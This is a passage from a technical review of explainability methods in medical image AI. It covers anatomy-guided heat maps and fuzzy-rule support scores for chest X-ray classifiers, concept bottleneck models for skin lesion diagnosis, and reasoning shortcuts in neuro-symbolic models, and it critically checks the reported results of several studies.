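The results for calcification contradict each other. The reported precision and F1 score imply that the network found about 98% of the films with calcification and wrongly flagged about 0.5% of the others. Those rates mean the AUROC must be at least 0.97, but the reported AUROC is 0.915.

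### Support scores on two films

The published VinBigData examples come from one film with an enlarged aorta and another with several findings:

| Predicted label | Probability | Heat inside lungs and heart | Rule strength or support score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aortic enlargement | 0.995 | 59.2% | 0.95 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.99 | 43.9% | 0.95 |
| Infiltration | 0.67 | 53.0% | 0.88 |
| Lung opacity | 0.94 | 58.7% | 0.60 |

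For the effusion, 56% of the heat lay outside the lungs and heart, yet the rule fired with a strength of about 0.95. Because that strength is a product of degrees, each degree must have been at least about 0.95. The system therefore treated this heat map as almost entirely inside the lungs, unless the rule measured "inside the lungs" in some other way.

The heat outside the lungs may be correct, because fluid collects at the bottom of the pleural space, where a lung outline can cut it off. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria extended their outline of the chest downwards for this reason in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026). The rule is more likely to be wrong, because it checks for an effusion inside the lungs, while the ontology places it in the pleural space. A doctor cannot detect this mismatch from a score of 0.95.

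The system explained the enlarged aorta with a "generic pulmonary rule". CheXmask has no outline of the aorta, so no rule could check whether the heat was on the aorta. The hottest area overlapped the radiologists' box, which suggests the network had found the right place. But the explanation describes heat in the upper lungs and beside the heart, which would fit many other findings.

On the second film, radiologists had marked infiltration and lung opacity. The network was much more confident about the opacity, but the opacity had the lower support score, so a doctor who distrusted low scores would have doubted a correct finding. The radiologists had also marked pleural thickening, which the network missed. Because the system explains only the labels it predicts, it produced no heat map, score or text for the thickening.

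The probability is one of the inputs to the support score, so the score is not an independent check on it. For example, if the ramp for "sufficient probability" ran from 0.5 to 0.9, lowering the probability from 0.9 to 0.7 would halve the strength of the effusion rule even if the heat map did not change.

No clinicians judged the explanations, and the team leaves evaluation by expert readers to future work. The team compared the heat maps with the radiologists' boxes. The hottest 20% of the film touched the right box in 99.9% of cases, but the team acknowledges that an area this large touches almost anything. They prefer to measure overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area), which averaged 0.43.

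The overlap for nodules and masses was also 0.43, which is surprisingly high for small findings. With a hot region that covers 20% of the film, an overlap this high is possible only if the boxes cover about 8.6% of the film, the area of a square 12 cm wide on a 40 cm film. A film can have several boxes, but most nodules are far smaller than this.

### A sister system that trains with the masks

Twelve days earlier, the same team had published a system that does use anatomy in training. Almughamisi, Abosamra and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy-Guided Hybrid CNN–ViT Model with Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, combined a transformer with a different convolutional network, EfficientNetV2, and trained them on NIH ChestX-ray14. Besides predicting 14 diseases, the network had to reproduce the CheXmask outlines, and a poor outline added to the training loss. The ablation added components in stages:

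| Version | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 and transformer | 0.8821 | 89.8% |
| With a loss that favours rare diseases | 0.8919 | 90.6% |
| With CheXmask outlines in training | 0.9012 | 91.4% |
| Full system, with masked heat maps and fuzzy rules | 0.9056 | 93.9% |

The outlines added 0.009 to the AUROC if that version also used the special loss, and 0.019 if it did not. A gain of this size is believable because *Anatomy-XNet* (2021), which used anatomical masks to guide a network's attention, improved classification by 1.1 to 2.6 points on three chest X-ray datasets.

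The 2.5-point rise in accuracy in the last row is harder to explain, because masked heat maps and fuzzy rules are applied after the diagnosis and should change neither accuracy nor AUROC. Almughamisi and colleagues describe the small change in AUROC as intentional, but there should have been none. The last two versions must have differed in some other way, such as their training or thresholds.

The outlines teach the network where the organs are but do not make it base its diagnoses on them. A network could outline the heart perfectly and still diagnose an enlarged heart from the word PORTABLE in the corner of the film. The heat map might reveal this, but the sister system multiplies each heat map by the mask, which deletes all heat outside the lungs and heart. The map would then show no heat in the corner, even though the word still influenced the diagnosis.

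The team reports that on average 95% of the heat lay within the lungs and heart, and takes this as evidence of sound anatomical reasoning. But if they measured it after the multiplication, even an untrained network would score close to 100%. They also report a Dice score of 1.00 for the outlines. When Chapagai and colleagues reran the network behind CheXmask on NIH films, the new lung masks matched the network's published ones with a Dice score of 0.997. A different network is unlikely to have matched them more closely, so the team may have compared the masks with themselves.

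Radiologists reportedly agreed with the sister system's explanations in 96% of cases, but the paper does not give the number of radiologists or cases. The review of *PulmoX-Net* is better documented. Clinicians rated 100 chest heat maps for plausibility, and the average score was 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from correctly classified films, so the review cannot show whether heat maps look less plausible when the diagnosis is wrong.

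The two systems' results also match too closely for the different networks the papers describe. Eight of the 14 disease AUROCs on NIH films are identical to four decimal places, and all seven on CheXpert agree to two decimal places. At least some of the figures probably come from the same network, but it is unclear which one.

### Does the heat show what the network used?

Early tests of heat maps were discouraging. Chapagai and colleagues write that some methods produced nearly the same map after researchers replaced the network's learned weights with random ones. Several methods also failed tests of localisation and repeatability in work that began with *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020).

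Grad-CAM passed the random-weights test in Chapagai and colleagues' own study. For some networks, it is also exact in a limited sense. If a network averages each feature map and feeds the averages into a single linear layer, the heat values add up to the label's score, apart from a constant, before negative values are set to zero. The map then shows how the score is distributed over the last grid, but not why the network found a pattern there.

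The ConvNeXtV2 part of the VinBigData system has this structure, so its heat maps break down part of the score by location. The equality does not hold for the sister system, which ends in three layers. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) sorted earlier medical networks by the same distinction.

Researchers can test faithfulness more directly by hiding parts of an image and recording how the prediction changes. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, restored a blank chest X-ray piece by piece, starting with the hottest areas on the Grad-CAM map of an ordinary classifier. The classifier's average score was 0.690, compared with 0.666 when they restored the pieces in random order. The heat map therefore contained some information about what the classifier used, but not much. Attention was a worse guide in language models that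 read X-rays. In MedGemma, the areas that received the most attention tended to matter slightly less to the answer than other areas.

The result of such a test depends on how researchers hide the pieces. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) removed squares from breast MRI scans in order of heat. If a map is faithful, the network's confidence should fall quickly. When they excluded the squares from the transformer's calculations, average confidence was 0.336 with Grad-CAM's order and 0.512 with a random order. When they painted the squares black instead, the figures were 0.347 and 0.355, so Grad-CAM looked hardly better than a random order. Most of the methods they compared highlighted the tumour on malignant scans, but the methods differed widely in faithfulness.

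### Could a low support score expose a wrong diagnosis?

Almughamisi and colleagues argue that the support score can help users judge whether a prediction is anatomically convincing. If the network predicts an effusion with high confidence but the heat is at the top of the lungs, the effusion rule will give a low score. A doctor who sees the conflict can look at the film again. The idea is reasonable, because the heat map might show that a network is relying on a mark in the corner of the film.

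Chapagai and colleagues tested a simpler version of this idea. They trained two networks on NIH films and applied them to films from NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each reported finding, they divided the share of heat inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupies. This corrects for the size of the chest in the image, since a chest that fills half the image would contain half the heat if the heat were spread evenly.

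They then measured how well this ratio separated correct findings from false alarms. The table shows the AUROCs for DenseNet-121, the convolutional network:

| Hospital data | Heat inside the chest | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Confidence was a better guide to errors than the heat ratio everywhere. Combining the two, with weights fitted on NIH films, never meaningfully improved error detection and made it worse in Hanoi, because more concentrated heat was associated with slightly more errors at NIH but fewer in Hanoi. False alarms usually had heat inside the chest too, because strong but misleading evidence for a disease tends to lie in the same organs as the disease.

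These results are evidence against using the overall share of heat inside the chest as a warning, but the support score is more specific. It is based on an effusion appearing low in the chest and a pneumothorax (air around the lung) appearing near the top. Heat in the wrong part of the lungs would pass Chapagai and colleagues' test but could still lower the support score.

The same design could test this claim. Researchers would remove the probability from the rules, calculate the support score for every reported finding, and measure whether adding the score to the network's confidence helps detect errors at a new hospital. They should also test scrambled rules, for example by scoring effusions with the pneumothorax rule. There would be enough errors to study, since 656 of DenseNet-121's 1,160 reported findings in Hanoi were false alarms.

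A further experiment could create the problem that the support score is supposed to catch by adding a small mark to most training films that show an effusion. Researchers could then test the network on healthy films with the same mark, and remove the mark from each film to confirm which false alarms depended on it. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) similarly uses edited images to verify that a region marked by experts determines a model's answer. If the support score works as intended, it should be low for the false alarms that disappear when the mark is removed and high for real effusions. The sister system would need to calculate the score before masking the heat maps, because masking would delete the heat on the mark.

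## Skin lesions: diagnosis from named clinical signs

A heat map shows where a network found evidence, but the doctor has to guess what the evidence was. A concept bottleneck model has to name it. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a system with two parts. The first, g, is a network that turns the image into scores for signs that doctors already use. The second, f, calculates the diagnosis from those scores alone:

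signs = g(image)
diagnosis = f(signs)

If a doctor changes a score, f recalculates the diagnosis. For example, a radiologist grading arthritis on a knee X-ray might notice that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, remove it from the list of signs and see whether the grade changes. This does not work with a network that predicts signs alongside the diagnosis, because it does not calculate the diagnosis from the signs.

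The training images need expert labels for both the signs and the diagnosis. Koh and colleagues compared several ways to train the two parts:

- **Independent:** f learns from the experts' signs, while g learns separately to predict them.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's imperfect scores.
- **Joint:** both learn together, and a weight λ sets how much a wrong sign counts relative to a wrong diagnosis.

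Joint training can change the scores g produces to improve the diagnosis, so a score can encode information unrelated to the sign it is named after. Researchers call this concept leakage.

### The seven-point checklist

Most bottleneck models learn f from data, but f can also be a rule that doctors already use. To check a mole for melanoma, doctors can look at it through a dermatoscope, a magnifier that reveals structures below the surface, and add up points:

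| Sign | Points |
|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | 2 |
| Blue-white veil | 2 |
| Atypical blood vessels | 2 |
| Irregular streaks | 1 |
| Irregular dots or globules | 1 |
| Irregular blotches | 1 |
| Regression structures, such as scar-like white areas | 1 |

On the seven-point checklist, a lesion that scores 3 or more points is suspicious. According to De Rosa, Russo and colleagues in *Seven Point Checklist*, the points come from a study of 342 lesions, 117 of them melanomas. A sign earned 2 points if its odds ratio was above 5, meaning that the odds of finding it were more than five times as high in melanomas as in the other lesions. The checklist detected 95% of the melanomas and correctly cleared 75% of the other lesions. Doctors who instead judged the overall pattern detected 91% and cleared 90%, so the simpler checklist produced more false alarms.

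The checklist can also miss melanomas. De Rosa and colleagues show an early melanoma whose only sign was regression, which earns 1 point. A revised checklist treats any single sign as suspicious. In *Dermoscopy of Small Diameter Melanomas with the Diagnostic Feasibility of Selected Algorithms*, the revised version detected 98% of melanomas larger than 5 mm but only 60% of smaller ones.

### Three points, or a 33% chance of three points

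Suppose a model gives an atypical pigment network a probability of 0.55 and irregular dots 0.60, and rules out the other five signs. Before a program can add up the points, it has to classify each sign as present or absent. With a threshold of 0.5, both signs count as present, so the lesion gets 2 + 1 = 3 points and is considered suspicious.

If the probabilities are well calibrated and the two signs are independent, there are four possibilities:

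| Atypical network | Irregular dots | Points | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 3 | 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33 |
| Present | Absent | 2 | 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22 |
| Absent | Present | 1 | 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.27 |
| Absent | Absent | 0 | 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18 |

The lesion's correct score is therefore twice as likely to be below 3 as to be 3. This assumes that the two signs are independent, but signs of melanoma tend to occur together. Without that assumption, the probability that both are present could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.55. A biopsy may be sensible even at 0.33, since missing a melanoma is much worse than removing a harmless mole. But a doctor who sees only "3 points" cannot tell that the probability of each sign was close to 0.5.

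Thresholding can also miss a suspicious lesion. Suppose another lesion has a probability of 0.45 for each of the three major signs and 0 for the rest. Every sign falls below the threshold, so the lesion gets 0 points. But if the signs are independent, the lesion has a 0.43 chance of having at least two of them, which would score 4 points or more. The program would flag the first lesion and clear the second, even though the second is more likely to meet the checklist's criterion. To avoid this, a program could add up the probabilities of all the combinations of signs that score at least 3 points. Seven signs have only 128 combinations, although the program would still need to estimate how the signs depend on each other.

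*AI-Enhanced 7-Point Checklist for Melanoma Detection Using Clinical Knowledge Graphs* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared the ordinary checklist with a weighted average of the signs' probabilities. It used a public collection of 1,011 cases, often called Derm7pt, in which experts had labelled the seven signs. With the same predicted signs, the checklist had an AUROC of 0.72 and the weighted average had 0.89. The system learned weights of 1.35 to 1.47 for the major signs and 0.92 to 0.97 for the minor ones. These are not very different from the checklist's 2 and 1 points, so most of the gain probably came from keeping the probabilities. Applying the original points to the probabilities would have tested this. Concept leakage may also have contributed, because the system trained its sign scores and its diagnosis together.

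The graded score is harder to interpret than a point total. As printed, its formula gives every lesion a melanoma probability between 0.50 and 0.73, even if no sign is present. This does not affect the AUROC, which depends only on how the lesions rank, but a doctor could not treat the number as the lesion's actual probability of being melanoma.

Recognizing the signs more accurately might not improve the ordinary checklist's performance much. In *Interpreting mechanisms of prediction for skin cancer diagnosis using multi-task learning* (2020), a workshop talk, the checklist performed about as well with signs predicted by a network as with the reference labels.

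### NeRD: learned rules turned into explanations

*NeRD* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) learns logical rules from labelled signs instead of using the checklist's points. It uses these rules to write short explanations, then trains a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) on those explanations.

The rules come from a method for concept bottleneck models developed in *LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025). It combines signs in pairs and tries 16 logical operations on each pair. The operations use arithmetic, as in Logic Tensor Networks, so "exactly one of A and B" becomes a + b − 2ab. For probabilities of 0.55 and 0.60, this gives 0.49, the sum of the two middle rows in the table of possibilities. Training determines which operation suits each pair and how strongly the resulting rule counts for each diagnosis.

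NeRD then writes an explanation for every training image. An invented melanoma illustrates the steps:

1. **Select.** The program keeps the melanoma rules that are true of the image's expert labels. Suppose these are "atypical network and no regular streaks" and "blue-white veil or irregular dots".
2. **Simplify.** It joins the rules, breaks them into short conditions and deletes duplicates.
3. **Ground.** Where a condition contains "or", it keeps only what is true of this image. The lesion has irregular dots but no veil, so the veil disappears.
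4. **Write.** A template lists the signs that are present, then those that are absent, and ends with the diagnosis: atypical network and irregular dots, no regular streaks, melanoma.

The program also removes statements that follow from others. For example, if an explanation says the pigment network is atypical, the program removes the statement that it is not typical. The explanations mention about six signs on average, while a bottleneck model for the same images scores 28 or 32 signs.

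Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, on these texts. The trained model does not run the rules, and it has access to the whole image while it generates both the signs and the diagnosis, so the diagnosis need not follow from the signs. NeRD is therefore not a bottleneck, and its rules influence the output without determining it. The training texts were also written by starting from the correct diagnosis and selecting signs that support it. The model may learn to do the same with a new image, first reaching a diagnosis and then listing signs that fit it.

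NeRD learns its rules from labelled images, not from an ontology, although Yang and colleagues call its explanations "ontology-grounded". The rules may also not be distinctive medical criteria. In Vemuri and colleagues' tests on everyday images, pairing concepts at random worked as well as learning which ones to pair, so many different sets of rules may fit the same data about equally well.

### Four images' difference

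Yang and colleagues tested NeRD on Derm7pt, where the task was to recognise melanoma, and on Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of skin photographs, where it was to separate malignant from benign conditions:

| System | Derm7pt: diagnoses correct | Derm7pt: signs correct | Fitzpatrick17k: diagnoses correct | Fitzpatrick17k: signs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 81.8% | – | 88.0% | – |
| Bottleneck, joint training | 79.5% | 75.0% | 88.4% | 79.7% |
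| Bottleneck, sequential training | 79.0% | 78.8% | 76.9% | 91.6% |
| NeRD | 80.8% | 76.8% | 88.7% | 94.1% |

The black box is InceptionV3, an image network that predicts only the diagnosis. It correctly diagnosed four more of the 395 Derm7pt test images than NeRD did, and four fewer of the 644 Fitzpatrick17k test images, so their accuracies are practically equal. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the explanations, because InceptionV3 and Qwen3-VL are very different networks. A fairer black box would be Qwen3-VL trained on the same images to give only the diagnosis.

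Accuracy also doesn't show how many melanomas the systems missed. About 100 of the Derm7pt test images show melanoma, so a program that never diagnosed it would be right about 74% of the time. The reported F1 scores imply that NeRD found 57 melanomas, the black box 44 and the sequential bottleneck model 22, so even NeRD missed more than four in ten.

The share of correct signs can also mislead. An average image in Fitzpatrick17k has 3 of the 32 signs, so marking every sign as absent would be correct 91% of the time. The sequential bottleneck model's 91.6% is hardly better. On Derm7pt, marking every sign as absent would score 75%. NeRD's figures cover only the signs it mentions, so they are not directly comparable with the bottleneck models' figures.

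To test whether the explanations make clinical sense, Yang and colleagues asked experts trained in dermatology to guess the diagnosis from the text alone. Three experts took part for Derm7pt and two for Fitzpatrick17k, and each read explanations of eight images. A confident correct guess scored 2 and a confident wrong one −2. NeRD's texts averaged 1.17 on Derm7pt and 0.94 on Fitzpatrick17k, compared with 0.67 and 0.81 for texts that listed every sign. The difference on Fitzpatrick17k is two points in total, which could result from one expert being confident instead of unsure about one text.

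These texts described training images, for which the program already had the correct signs and diagnosis. The ratings therefore support NeRD's way of selecting signs, but they do not cover the explanations that the finished model writes for new patients. The experts also did not see the images, so they could not check whether the signs were there.

### What happens when someone corrects a sign

NeRD's shorter explanations should leave a doctor with less to correct. Yang and colleagues simulated this on Derm7pt by choosing cases in which both the diagnosis and at least one sign were wrong. They replaced the wrong signs with the reference labels and had the system diagnose the lesion again:

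| | Sequential bottleneck | NeRD |
|---|---|---|
| Cases corrected | 82 | 73 |
| Signs corrected per case | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| Diagnoses put right | 16 | 20 |
| Gain in accuracy on the whole test set | 4.1 points | 5.1 points |

NeRD gained more from fewer corrections. But the simulation corrected only wrong diagnoses, whereas a real doctor doesn't know in advance which diagnoses are wrong and would sometimes change a sign that was right. The simulation also could not show corrections making a diagnosis worse, because there were only two possible diagnoses and the first was always wrong, so any change was an improvement. A language model may change its answer just because it is asked again, so the experiment needed a control in which NeRD received its original explanation uncorrected.

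After the corrections, the bottleneck model had every sign right in 82 cases but still misdiagnosed 66 of them. Either the model had learned poorly how to get from signs to a diagnosis, or the signs did not contain enough information to identify the disease.

Corrections by real doctors have been less successful. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology a bottleneck model with a slider for each sign. Each doctor diagnosed ten lesions as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. Seven of them used the sliders, making 93 changes. The signs generally became more accurate, but the model's diagnoses did not, and only 14 of the changes altered a diagnosis. The doctors who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, and the others 78.0%.

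The study was small, and the doctors made nearly half of the changes either to explore the model or because they were unsure about a sign. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model gave the signs different importance than the doctors did. A written rule avoids this problem because anyone who knows the checklist can predict the effect of a change. If a doctor removes the atypical network from the 3-point example, the total falls to 1 and the lesion no longer counts as suspicious.

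In other simulations, reported in *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (2026), replacing 18 predicted signs with reference labels raised accuracy by 8.8 points to 82.8%, while entering wrong signs made the diagnoses worse. Even correct changes may not help with medical images from other sources. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) notes that corrections often require specialist knowledge and do not consistently improve results on such images.

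### Training a model to use the signs that doctors use

If a model and doctors disagree about which signs matter, developers can try to make the model weigh the signs more as the doctors do. Pang, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models*, did this using ratings of each sign's importance to each diagnosis as high, medium or low. During training, a program deletes one sign at a time and measures how much the probability of the diagnosis changes. The loss penalises small changes for important signs and large changes for unimportant ones.

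For example, a model might identify a cell as an eosinophil, a type of white blood cell with red granules, with probability 0.90. If deleting the granules' colour lowers that probability to 0.30, the change is 0.60. Colour is an important sign, so the penalty is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. The cell's shape is an unimportant sign, so if deleting it lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.85, the penalty is the change itself, 0.05.

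A pathologist ranked the signs for blood cells. Pang and colleagues then tested the model on two collections with different stains and equipment, and included a control with random rankings. The table gives the F1 scores:

| Test images | No ranking | Random ranking | Pathologist's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scirep | 66.3 | 67.4 | 70.5 |
| RaabinWBC | 54.5 | 52.7 | 58.4 |

The pathologist's ranking did better than the random one on both collections, but the confidence intervals are wide and some of them overlap.

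For skin images, Pang and colleagues took the ranking from the discussion in the article that introduced the sign labels, not from an ontology or a new survey of dermatologists. The ranking raised F1 by 1.3 to 4.4 points for all six versions of the model on a collection from another source. However, they ran no random control for skin, and several gains were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. The best version reached an F1 of only 60.1 on that collection, compared with 77.1 on images like those it was trained on.

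When several signs are important, the penalty also pushes the model towards requiring all of them, because it is lowest when deleting any one reverses the diagnosis. Under the seven-point checklist, however, various combinations of signs are enough.

### The cost in accuracy

A bottleneck may reduce accuracy because it discards everything in the image that the list of signs does not cover. Koh and colleagues found no loss on knee X-rays, where the average error in the arthritis grade was 0.418 for the joint bottleneck model and 0.441 for a standard network. The ten signs were the ones radiologists use for grading, which probably helped. In identifying 200 bird species, the standard network was wrong 17.5% of the time, the joint bottleneck model 19.9% and the independent one 24.0%.

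Recent results also vary. *Certified, Not Explained* (2026) predicted that a bottleneck would lower its medical classifier's AUROC by at most 0.01 to 0.02, but the actual drop was about 0.027. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes a method that selects its own concepts without expert labels. The method came within two percentage points of a black box on a set of skin images, but that black box was weak.

However, automatically chosen concepts may not be useful to a doctor. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), the concepts that language models proposed for skin images included ones no photograph could show, such as "warm to the touch". In the same study, using fewer concepts in an explanation always lowered accuracy, even when the concepts were good.

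A bottleneck can lose accuracy because the network misreads the signs or because the signs leave out useful information. Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology*, separated these causes by taking the signs from clinicians' labels or written descriptions instead of predicting them from images. They combined 20,411 records from four collections and used 48 signs. A classifier that used only these signs to distinguish nine groups of skin disease had an AUROC of 0.856, compared with 0.891 for the same type of classifier using features that a network had extracted from the images.

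This suggests that even a network that identified all 48 signs perfectly would lose some accuracy. Adding more signs of a similar kind might not help much, since Wermelinger and colleagues removed up to 18 of the 48 without a significant fall in AUROC. Part of the gap may instead come from the labels. For two of the four collections, a language model extracted the signs from captions, and a sign the caption did not mention could be recorded as absent.

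## How a network can obey the rules and misread the signs

Bottleneck models usually learn from images on which experts have labelled every sign. Hospitals rarely have such labels, but they have diagnoses. A developer can therefore give a network a medical rule that links signs to a diagnosis, and train it until the rule turns the signs it predicts into the right diagnoses. But wrong signs can also produce the right diagnoses. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, gave the first in-depth analysis of this failure, which they call a reasoning shortcut.

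### Right diagnoses for the wrong reasons

Suppose a rule calls a skin lesion suspicious if and only if it has a blue-white veil or an atypical pigment network. The training images have labels for the diagnosis but none for the signs. Two models trained on these images might report the following:

| Signs on the lesion | Correct diagnosis | Model A reports | Model B reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Not suspicious | Neither | Neither |
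| Veil only | Suspicious | Veil | Veil |
| Atypical network only | Suspicious | Atypical network | Veil |
| Both | Suspicious | Both | Veil |

Both models get every diagnosis right and never break the rule. They have the same training loss, so nothing in training favours A. But when a lesion has only an atypical network, B wrongly reports a veil as the basis for its diagnosis.

The example shows why consistency does not establish faithfulness. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) describes a common belief that complying with medical or other knowledge makes signs easier to understand. A program that counts rule violations gives A and B the same perfect score, so the score is not evidence that the stated reasons are true. B's explanation states the rule correctly but misdescribes the image, as with the invented chest X-ray of the patient in intensive care.

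False reasons can also lead to wrong decisions. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) notes that shortcuts undermine users' corrections, among other things. If a doctor sees that a lesion has no veil and deletes that sign from B's report, the rule changes a correct diagnosis to an incorrect "not suspicious" unless the doctor also adds the atypical network.

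A second rule can expose the error. Suppose the clinic decides that every lesion with a veil goes on an urgent list. Model B puts all suspicious lesions on the list, including those without a veil. A third model that reports every suspicious lesion as "atypical network" would leave the list empty. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* uses the standard example in this research, a self-driving car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights. The car can confuse the two and still stop correctly. If an ambulance reuses the same network with a rule that allows it to pass red lights in an emergency, it may drive on when there are people in the road.

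The mix of signs may differ at a new clinic. If 20 of every 100 suspicious lesions at the training clinic had only an atypical network, B gave a false reason for those 20. At a clinic where 70 of every 100 do, B gives a false reason for 70, although its diagnoses are still right. If the training clinic never saw an atypical network without a veil, a model that recognises only veils would have made no mistakes in training, but at the new clinic it would wrongly diagnose those 70 lesions as not suspicious.

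### When a shortcut is possible

A shortcut is possible if a model can exchange or merge the meanings of signs without changing the diagnosis of any training case. In symbols, let g be the signs that are really on a lesion, α(g) the signs the model reports, and β the rule that turns signs into a diagnosis. The model has learned a shortcut if

α(g) ≠ g for at least one combination of signs g, but
β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

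For Model B, g is "atypical network only", α(g) is "veil only", and β gives "suspicious" for both. This version of the condition assumes that the rule is correct, that the signs are visible in the image, and that the model always predicts the same signs for a given true combination. Shortcuts can therefore arise even when the rule is correct and the data are unlimited and error-free.

Marconato and colleagues also showed how to count these shortcuts. In the lesion example, a model has to report "neither" for a lesion with neither sign, because any other report would lead to a diagnosis of suspicious. It can report each of the three suspicious combinations (the first sign alone, the second alone, or both) as any of the three. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to get every diagnosis right, of which one identifies the signs correctly and 26 are shortcuts.

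The number of ways a model can read the signs and still get every result right grows very quickly with the number of signs. On the seven-point checklist, 114 of the 128 possible combinations of signs score at least 3 points and 14 score less. A model trained only on whether lesions score at least 3 could map true combinations to predicted ones in 14¹⁴ × 114¹¹⁴ ways, or about 10²⁵⁰, and get every result right. Most of these mappings are absurd, and no network would learn them. The count shows how little the diagnoses constrain the signs a model predicts, but not how likely a mistake is.

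Penalties in the training loss do not avoid the problem. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) explains that turning a strict rule into a soft, arithmetic one usually preserves its shortcuts, because any solution that perfectly satisfies the strict rule also perfectly satisfies the soft one. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a cruder failure, in which a model satisfies a rule trivially. For example, a model that never reports a veil never violates the rule "a lesion with a veil is suspicious".

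### How often it happens

Marconato and colleagues tested three ways of combining networks with rules: Logic Tensor Networks, a penalty called the semantic loss, and DeepProbLog, which adds up the probabilities of all the sign combinations that imply an answer. The models had to add two handwritten digits, which played the part of the signs, and were trained with only the sum as a label. The training data contained every possible pair of digits. Depending on the method, between 83 and 100% of the models that fitted the sums almost perfectly had learned a shortcut. One possible shortcut is to report the two digits in the wrong order, which does not change their sum.

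In a harder version, the training data contained only 16 of the 100 pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. Logic Tensor Networks got nearly every sum right (an F1 score of 98.1%) while misreading almost every digit (0.3%).

The most realistic test used photographs of real driving scenes, with 21 signs such as red lights and pedestrians. DeepProbLog scored 71.4% for the car's action but only 39.4% for the signs. The sign score was low partly because the images were difficult, since even a network trained directly on labels for the signs reached only 60.3%. The 21-point gap between the two sign scores is a better estimate of what DeepProbLog lost by learning signs from actions alone.

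There is much less evidence from medicine. *MARS* (2024), the clearest biomedical case, describes a system that uses logical rules to predict how drugs work from a graph of biomedical facts, not from images. Its developers found a shortcut based on how many links an item in the graph has. They reduced the problem, but only on a pruned graph built for this task. It is therefore uncertain how often shortcuts occur in diagnostic imaging, although the counting argument applies to any rule that lets different signs lead to the same diagnosis.

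### Finding a shortcut

The most direct test is to have experts label the signs on a sample of test images and compare their labels with the model's reports. Average accuracy across all images is not enough. In *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification*, a network identified the type of calcification in lung nodules with 89.9% accuracy. When the researchers gave every type equal weight, accuracy fell to 44.9%, because the network did well on common types and badly on rare ones. The network had learned from radiologists' labels, so it was probably misreading the rare types rather than using a shortcut, but an average can hide a shortcut in the same way.

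*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes a measure called concept collapse, the share of possible sign combinations that a model never predicts. Model B predicts only two of the four combinations, so its collapse is 0.5. A model that always swaps the two signs predicts all four, so its collapse is 0, but it is wrong about every lesion that has just one sign.

Without labels for the signs, researchers can train several models and compare their outputs. If the models give the same diagnoses but different signs, the training data do not determine what the signs mean. Agreement on the signs is weaker evidence that the models read them correctly, since all the models may have learned the same shortcut.

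Developers can also look for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) describes a program that searches for other meanings of a network's outputs that would satisfy the same rules. For the driving task, it found 10,000 alternatives, the most it was set to find, in about half a second. The program used only a few artificial examples of that task, so the full training data might rule out some of the alternatives. When the researchers fixed the meanings of outputs one at a time, they had to fix all 21 to eliminate every alternative.

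### What the remedies cost

In the lesion example, labelling the signs on lesions with only an atypical network reduces the 27 possible mappings to 9. Also labelling the lesions with only a veil leaves 3, because the model can still misreport lesions that have both signs. In the worst case, experts would have to label examples of every combination of signs. Choosing the labels carefully can reduce the number needed. In one of Takemura and colleagues' examples, two labels were enough to decide between eight possible assignments of meaning, but this assumed that each output had one fixed meaning.

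Labelling a few examples may also have no effect. On the task with 16 pairs of digits, Logic Tensor Networks still scored 0.2% on digits when some of the digits were labelled. Adding a penalty that encouraged the model to use all the digits raised the score to 98.6%. With the same labels and penalty, the model trained with the semantic loss reached only 41.5%.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes a method that needs only a few labelled examples of each sign, which the network compares with each image. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* reports that this method prevented all shortcuts on tasks with digits and simple shapes, but that neither it nor ordinary labels for the signs did so on the driving task. The method's theoretical guarantee requires each sign to form a separate cluster in the network's internal representation, which may be unrealistic for signs that look alike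 or often appear together. Vision-language models could supply labels at little cost, but they sometimes misidentify even basic visual concepts.

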